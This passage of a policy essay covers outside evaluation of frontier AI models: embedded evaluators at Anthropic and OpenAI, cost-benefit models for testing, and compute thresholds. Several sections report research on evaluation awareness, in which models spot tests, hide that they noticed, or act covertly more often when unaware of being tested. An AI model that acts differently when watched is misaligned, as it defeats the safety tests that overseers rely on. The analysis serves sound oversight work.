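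To protect the company's secrets, evaluators would use its computers, see only what their work required and take few notes away. Working on site is safer in this respect than testing remotely, because deep remote access means sending powerful credentials over the internet, and whoever stole them might be able to copy the model or remove its safety controls.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised, and what followed

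On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to permanently hosting outside evaluators, who would have desks, company laptops and much the same permissions as its own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. It announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier,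 Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish, so these terms give METR more freedom than Anthropic had first wanted.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models work covertly against their developers and to judge whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study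 the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects are useful, but they don't give assessors employee-like access. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish its results for internal-only models, the kind that caused the trouble in July. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. thezvi adds that nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows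 its own safety rules.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce may return in early 2027 with broader access. Altman had already promised more than this, which undermines what would otherwise be a fair defence of a pilot.

### Capture, leaks and too few people

Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to like them, or hope to work with them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and making them wait before they take a job with the developer. They would also rule out significant commercial ties and any payment that depends on the result. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture, seems to fall short of these standards. Anthropic pays Accenture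 directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. The safeguards also don't address the developer's power to choose its evaluators, which the random assignment in Anthropic's June framework would handle better.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve each member of the assessment teams and decide which staff they meet. Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Before its programme began, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they thought the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's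 *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. A clear written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would help both sides, whoever is right.

Developers worry more about leaks. An evaluator on site may overhear things unrelated to the assessment, and may later work for a rival. Charnock and colleagues answer that an evaluator with a strict waiting period could be less of a threat than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor at once. Anthropic has gone further and separated the METR team from METR's other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The worry has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which covered only public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes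 they obtained nothing sensitive.

The shortage of people is harder to answer. The security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. A small team can be useful, since American nuclear plants may have as few as two resident inspectors each, but a reactor changes less often than an AI lab's systems, which may get new software and permissions every week. Charnock and colleagues hope that demand will draw more people into the field, and that standard contracts and shared methods will save time. They concede that, for now, evaluators may have to take staff away from testing models before release.

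That would be a poor trade if it left nobody outside the company to test models just before their public release. Money may be less of an obstacle than expertise, at least for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Companies can make a small team more effective by giving it good records and answering its questions quickly.

A developer that refuses to host anyone avoids all these costs and the bad publicity that an honest report might bring. Charnock and colleagues accept that a voluntary system can leave cooperating companies worse off. A legal duty to grant access would remove the advantage of refusing, and the FRONTIER Act would partly create such a duty by fining the largest developers if they denied an IVO access.

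## How the right amount of testing changes with capability and with the quality of tests

Testing a model takes time that evaluators could spend on other models, and it delays the release if the developer waits for the results. Whether a test is worth the time and delay depends on how dangerous the model is likely to be and how often the test would reveal the danger, both of which have been changing quickly.

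### When a test pays for itself

Let $L$ be the loss from a disaster that a model might cause, and $p$ the chance that it would cause it if nobody tested. If the danger is real, the test has a chance $s$ of revealing it, and the developer or the government can then avert a share $m$ of the loss. A test is worth having when

$$p \times s \times m \times L > C,$$

where $C$ is the cost of the test, the delay and any false alarms, in which a test holds back a harmless model.

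The numbers in this example are illustrative. The disaster would cost $1 billion, the test reveals a real danger 60% of the time, and the response averts 80% of the loss. The evaluators charge $3 million and the delay costs another $0.5 million. The test wrongly flags one harmless model in 20. If each false alarm costs $10 million, that adds about $0.5 million on average, bringing the total cost of testing a model to about $4 million.

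For a model with a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster, the benefit in millions of dollars is

$$0.001 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 1{,}000 = 0.48,$$

so the test costs about eight times what it saves. For a more capable model with a 2% chance, the benefit is $9.6 million and the test easily pays for itself. The two sides are equal when $p$ is about 0.8%.

If the test becomes worse and reveals a real danger only 20% of the time, the benefit of testing the more capable model falls to $3.2 million, which is less than the test costs. But the model is as dangerous as before, with an expected loss of $20 million, so the low benefit of testing doesn't show that an unrestricted release is safe. A bad test is a reason to look for a better one or to limit who gets the model.

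The same rule helps decide how many tests to run. Suppose a second test, as good as the first but independent of it, would reveal 60% of the dangers that the first missed. It would raise the total chance of detection by $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. For the model with a 2% chance of disaster, the second test would be worth $3.84 million, slightly less than it costs. If the chance were 3%, the test would be worth $5.76 million, more than it costs. More testing is justified for more dangerous models, but only if the extra tests find something new. A model that behaved well in the first test because it recognised the test would probably recognise a similar one.

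Delay costs little in this example because we assume that evaluators do nearly all their work while the developer is getting the release ready. Otherwise the delay can easily cost more than the test. METR's standard evaluation of how well a model handles long tasks typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The evaluators make about 1,000 runs, restart those that break, and check by hand for cheating. If Marlowe's Kestrel had to wait ten days for such a test, at $20 million a day, the delay alone would cost $200 million. With a 2% chance of a $20 billion attack and the original values of $s$ and $m$, the test would be worth only $192 million. Starting the test on copies saved during training could avoid most of the wait, and the test would then be worth far more than it costs.

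Nobody can measure $p$ this precisely before a test, and the rule leaves out what evaluators learn from one model that helps them test the next. The rule is mainly useful for showing which number a disagreement depends on. Two people may agree about how dangerous models are and still disagree about mandatory testing because one of them trusts the tests more.

### A cheap screen before the full test

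Suppose ten models are due for release, and a full test costs $3 million for each. Testing them all would cost $30 million. A quick automated screen at $0.1 million each would cost $1 million for the ten. If it sent three of them on to the full test, the total would be

$$10 \times 0.1 + 3 \times 3 = 10 \text{ million dollars},$$

a saving of $20 million.

If the screen clears a dangerous model by mistake, the $1 billion loss may follow. The full test might not have prevented that loss, but it would have saved $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 1{,}000 = 480$ million dollars on average. The screen is therefore worth using only if it causes fewer than $20 / 480 \approx 0.042$ such mistakes per ten models, or about one per 240 models.

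The screen has to catch a larger share of dangerous models when each model is more likely to be dangerous. If each has a 2% chance, ten models will include 0.2 dangerous ones on average, and the screen must catch about 79% of these to be better than giving every model the full test. If each has only a 0.1% chance, even a screen that missed every danger would cost less than ten full tests, but at that level of risk the full tests aren't worth their cost anyway.

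Developers and governments can check a screen by running it on models that experts have already found to be dangerous. If it flagged all 13 models in such a check, they could be about 95% confident that it catches at least 79% of similar models. Thirteen versions of one model would be much weaker evidence, since a screen that flagged one would probably flag them all.

### How likely is a serious loss?

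The evidence that $p$ has risen is strongest for hacking, where Mythos took over a simulated company network and OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Neither result gives the chance of a billion-dollar attack, but companies can no longer assume that their models are unable to carry out a complex attack.

For biological weapons, the best public evidence about novices is more reassuring but older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The participants worked on five tasks that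 together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference was also not statistically significant. People with models did tend to get further through the procedures, with a larger share of them reaching each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

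Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out either a doubling of a novice's chances or no effect at all.

The trial also shows why written tests can overstate $p$. Models were outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, yet they often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. In hindsight, the companies look cautious for taking precautions in 2025, when they could not rule out that their models would help novices. But the trial did not include trained biologists or the more capable models of 2026.

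A small $p$ is not enough to make biological tests a waste of money, because $L$ may be enormous. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, then with the original test the benefit at a chance of one in 100,000 is

$$0.00001 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 4.8 \text{ million dollars},$$

still more than the $4 million cost. No trial with 153 people could show that the chance was lower than that. It could show that a particular benchmark was a poor guide to danger, which would be a reason to replace the benchmark.

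### How much does a test reveal?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can reduce $s$. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well 12 models can tell a test from real use. The researchers collected records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, then asked each model questions such as whether an exchange seemed natural or planned. The main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5.

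The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. The models that most need testing may therefore be the hardest to test. But Li and colleagues measured only whether a model can spot a test when asked. During ordinary work, a model might never check whether it is being tested, or might detect the test and behave as usual.

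Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its thoughts about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such thoughts. The paper treats this as direct evidence that awareness changes the results of safety tests. But according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a similar experiment by Knecht and colleagues on open-weight models, which anyone can download, changed the models' answers only slightly if at all. Awareness may affect some kinds of model or behaviour much more than others, so it would be wrong to discount every test's results by the same amount.

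Developers usually check whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions that it may be in one. Li and colleagues recount Anthropic's finding that such mentions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. A low count is less informative than a high one, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evaluators can make their tests harder to recognise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in response to prompts from real use, except in tests of jailbreaks. The report also warns that a model may know it is being tested without saying so. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that a test can still show how a suspicious model will behave if the tasks are the same as those in real use, because the model should be just as suspicious of the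 real ones. This works well for ordinary programming, but less well for high-stakes tasks that models rarely get in real use, because a model has good reason to suspect that those are tests.

Tests can also become too easy. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. In January 2026, METR more than doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, which made its estimates noticeably more precise. Little more than three months later, the best models had reached the limit of the new set too. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results that May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

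Even below that limit, the estimates are rough. METR said in March 2026 that it doesn't know exactly how long its tasks take people. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A model with a reported horizon of ten hours might therefore have a true horizon of four. Estimates are also rough on a separate set of tasks, which models must answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra came close to the top of that set, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could place the model's horizon only between eight minutes and an hour.

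A test can become too easy to separate the most capable models. A set of tasks that is reliable up to 16 hours can still identify models that can do eight-hour tasks. But if officials are concerned about models that can do week-long tasks, the set can't distinguish those models from others that score at the top. Officials then have to treat every top-scoring model as dangerous, which means more false alarms, or clear them all and miss the dangerous ones. Longer tasks would solve this problem, but not the separate problem of a model behaving well because it recognises the test.

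### What holding a model back achieves

Testing prevents a loss only if somebody acts on the result, and what they can achieve depends partly on other developers. Once another company has released an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability, keeping the tested model off the market does much less good. The open-weight model also won't have the tested model's safeguards.

If open-weight models trail the leaders by about four months, that is roughly how long a refusal can keep an ability from the public. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over the first year after release, and an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months. Holding the first model back averts a third of the loss instead of 80%. With a 2% chance of disaster and the better test, the benefit is

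$$0.02 \times 0.6 \times \frac{1}{3} \times 1{,}000 = 4 \text{ million dollars},$$

which only just covers the cost.

The four months are worth more if defenders use them. If banks and hospitals repair enough flaws to avoid half of the later damage as well, the share averted rises to

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{2}{3},$$

and the benefit doubles to $8 million. This favours telling defenders what a test has found while the model is still off the market, as Ball and Frazier and Third Way propose. It also means that the same delay buys more protection against hacking than against biological weapons. A company can repair software in days or weeks, but nobody can develop and stockpile a new vaccine for a whole country in four months.

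The gap is an average and could be longer for a particular danger. The gap would matter less if open-weight models had to pass the same tests, but a country can't easily enforce its law against a foreign developer that has already put its model online.

### Why a fixed compute threshold drifts

Laws that require testing above a fixed amount of training compute also become outdated. Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips let more companies exceed it, including those whose models don't add to existing dangers.

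Suppose it takes $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026 to train a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack, and better methods halve this amount every year. By 2029 it would take

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{26}}{2^3} = 5 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP},$$

half the threshold in California and in the FRONTIER Act. In the same year, a company using older methods might spend $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on a mediocre model for answering customers' questions. The law would cover the mediocre model and exempt the dangerous one. Raising the threshold would free the first company but let even more dangerous models through, while lowering it would do the reverse. No single figure corrects both errors.

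Lawmakers have prepared for this in different ways:

| Rule or proposal | What can change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Computation, revenue and spending thresholds, but only upwards | The Under Secretary, with a review at least every two years |
| EU AI Act | The computation threshold; the Commission can also add individual models below it | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Definitions of a frontier model and a large developer | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
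| Anthropic's June framework | Criteria for covered developers, and perhaps a capability threshold later | A government agency would review the criteria at least yearly |

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider better algorithms when setting the thresholds. But better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a computation threshold, and the bill only allows it to be raised. This restriction protects small companies from officials who might keep expanding their authority. Even raising the threshold would be slow compared with the pace of AI development, because the change would take effect at least 180 days after the final regulation.

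The EU has the most useful combination, since it can correct both errors without new legislation. In practice, though, the understaffed AI Office would first have to find the dangerous model. California's yearly review is frequent enough, but the legislature may take another year to act on the advice.

Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls. Measuring a model's capability requires testing it, so such a threshold would work best with a cheap screen. At the illustrative price of $0.1 million each, screening 100 models below the computation threshold would cost $10 million, about as much as three full tests. The law could then require a full test for any model that did well enough on the screen, whatever its developer had spent on training.

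### Should demands tighten as models improve?

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. The proposals go far beyond SB 53. The state would set minimum safety standards, and companies would need independent tests before release and during training and use. Officials could order an emergency shutdown or limit recursive self-improvement. The risk of catastrophe will grow unless oversight becomes stronger as AI does, according to the announcement, reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

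To improve the quality of testing, the panel also wants California to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A METR employee had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories. Most of the panel's ideas would need new laws.

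The case for tightening is simple if tests keep working, since a higher $p$ or a higher $L$ makes the same test more valuable. But $s$ may fall as models improve. If the chance of disaster doubled from 2% to 4% while the chance of detecting the danger halved from 60% to 30%, the benefit would be

$$0.04 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 1{,}000 = 9.6 \text{ million dollars},$$

exactly what it was before. The expected loss without a test would have doubled, however, so the government would need to do something else as well. It could require stronger safeguards for every model of that kind, or begin with a staged release. The panel's demand for independent checks during training is useful here because it doesn't depend on a single test at the end.

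The best evidence for stricter testing would be a large effect in a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial with current models, especially if laboratory tests had predicted it. A series of accidents that got worse with each new generation of models would also support stricter testing. The case would weaken if more capable models kept appearing without any increase in harm and similar trials kept finding little effect.

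### Should they wait for better tests?

A requirement to pass a test is hard to defend if the test often misses real dangers or flags harmless models. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus and warn that some new safety practices may undermine established methods of managing risk. A law that names a bad test may also entrench it. On this view, governments should fund research and keep the rules light until evaluators have reliable tests.

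Anthropic's framework allows this approach. It suggests that policymakers could start with lighter enforcement and revisit the choice as models become more capable and independent evaluation matures. But these two changes may not happen together. METR's experience suggests that models can outgrow a better test within months of its release. If a government waits for both changes before tightening enforcement, a model could cause a disaster first.

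Waiting also slows the improvement of tests, because evaluators learn by testing real models and comparing the results with what happens later. A government can therefore require testing and publication of the results now, but not require models to pass until the tests are better. Companies would still bear the cost of the tests, but an unreliable result couldn't by itself keep a harmless model off the market. For dangers as large as a pandemic, officials might reasonably want the power to block a release even if the test is imperfect.

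The case for waiting would be stronger if competent evaluators disagreed. If METR and UK AISI tested the same model in the same month and reached opposite conclusions, a law that relied on either result would be close to arbitrary. The case would also be stronger if models did badly in tests but similar ones from other companies proved harmless after release. If test results reliably predicted how models behaved after release, there would be little reason to wait.

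### Less for familiar models, more for new ones

Testing every release equally thoroughly wastes effort on models similar to those already on sale. Users have tried the older models millions of times, so $p$ for a close copy is probably low. If an open-weight model can do the same things, $m$ is low too, because holding back the copy would prevent little harm. The effort saved could go to the few models that do something new.

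The EU's relief for similar models follows this reasoning, and so does Anthropic's framework, under which a developer would publish a new system card only when a model is materially more capable in one of the four dangerous fields than any it had released before, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. The regular risk reports could also become more frequent if progress speeds up. I expect this would suit a leading developer well. But a company that has already released a dangerous model would not have to publish a new system card for another that was equally dangerous, so a lot would depend on how carefully evaluators had examined the first.

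A familiar model can also become dangerous without any further training. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" covers changes in how a developer offers a model, such as letting customers train it further, adding a new feature or publishing its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy). A regime that loosens its demands for familiar models should make exceptions for all of these changes, especially publishing the weights, which a developer can't undo.

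This approach seems the best use of scarce evaluators, provided that someone checks the screen. Clean results from full tests of the models it has cleared would support the approach, but only slowly. In the earlier example, the screen clears seven models out of ten and breaks even when about 0.6% of those it clears are dangerous. One dangerous model among the first few tested would cast serious doubt on the screen, but evaluators would need around 500 clean results to be confident that the true rate was below 0.6%. Running the screen on models known to be dangerous is therefore a much quicker way to judge it.

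### Or should the effort move to monitoring and resilience?

A release test takes place before anyone has used the model for real work, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Monitoring examines what the model does after release. It can catch dangers that no tester imagined, and it continues to work when users attach new tools. Embedded assessors can check that the monitoring works. Businesses that use AI agents can also help. In *United States*, a summary of the rules for AI developers, Tam suggests that these businesses limit each agent's permissions and prepare a way to switch it off.

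Once people have downloaded a copy of a model, the developer can't see what they do with it or shut it down, so monitoring is a poor substitute for testing a model before its weights become public. It is a better substitute when the model stays on the developer's own computers, though monitoring may still detect an attack too late, as OpenAI's did in July.

Resilience means making society harder to hurt and quicker to recover. The second half of Anthropic's framework is about this, including disease surveillance, stockpiles, stronger infrastructure and the capacity to respond to an attack. These protect people whether the attacker uses an American model, a foreign one or none at all. In the rule, they reduce $L$. If better preparation cut the loss from $1 billion to $400 million, the test of a model with a 2% chance of disaster would be worth

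$$0.02 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 400 = 3.84 \text{ million dollars},$$

slightly less than its cost. Society could then test such models less and still be safer than before.

But this kind of preparation takes years, as Anthropic acknowledges, and nobody can do it during a crisis. A government that cut testing today because it planned to have better hospitals and stronger networks in 2030 would leave people less protected until then. It makes sense to start on resilience now and reduce testing for a particular danger once the protection against it exists.

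Where the harm comes from should affect how governments divide the money. If most serious attacks over the next few years involved downloaded or stolen models, better tests by the leading developers would have prevented few of them, and resilience would deserve a much larger share. If monitoring stopped most of the other attacks early, that would favour spending more on it. If a newly released model caused a catastrophe through an ability that a month of expert testing would have revealed, that would be a strong argument for spending more on release tests.
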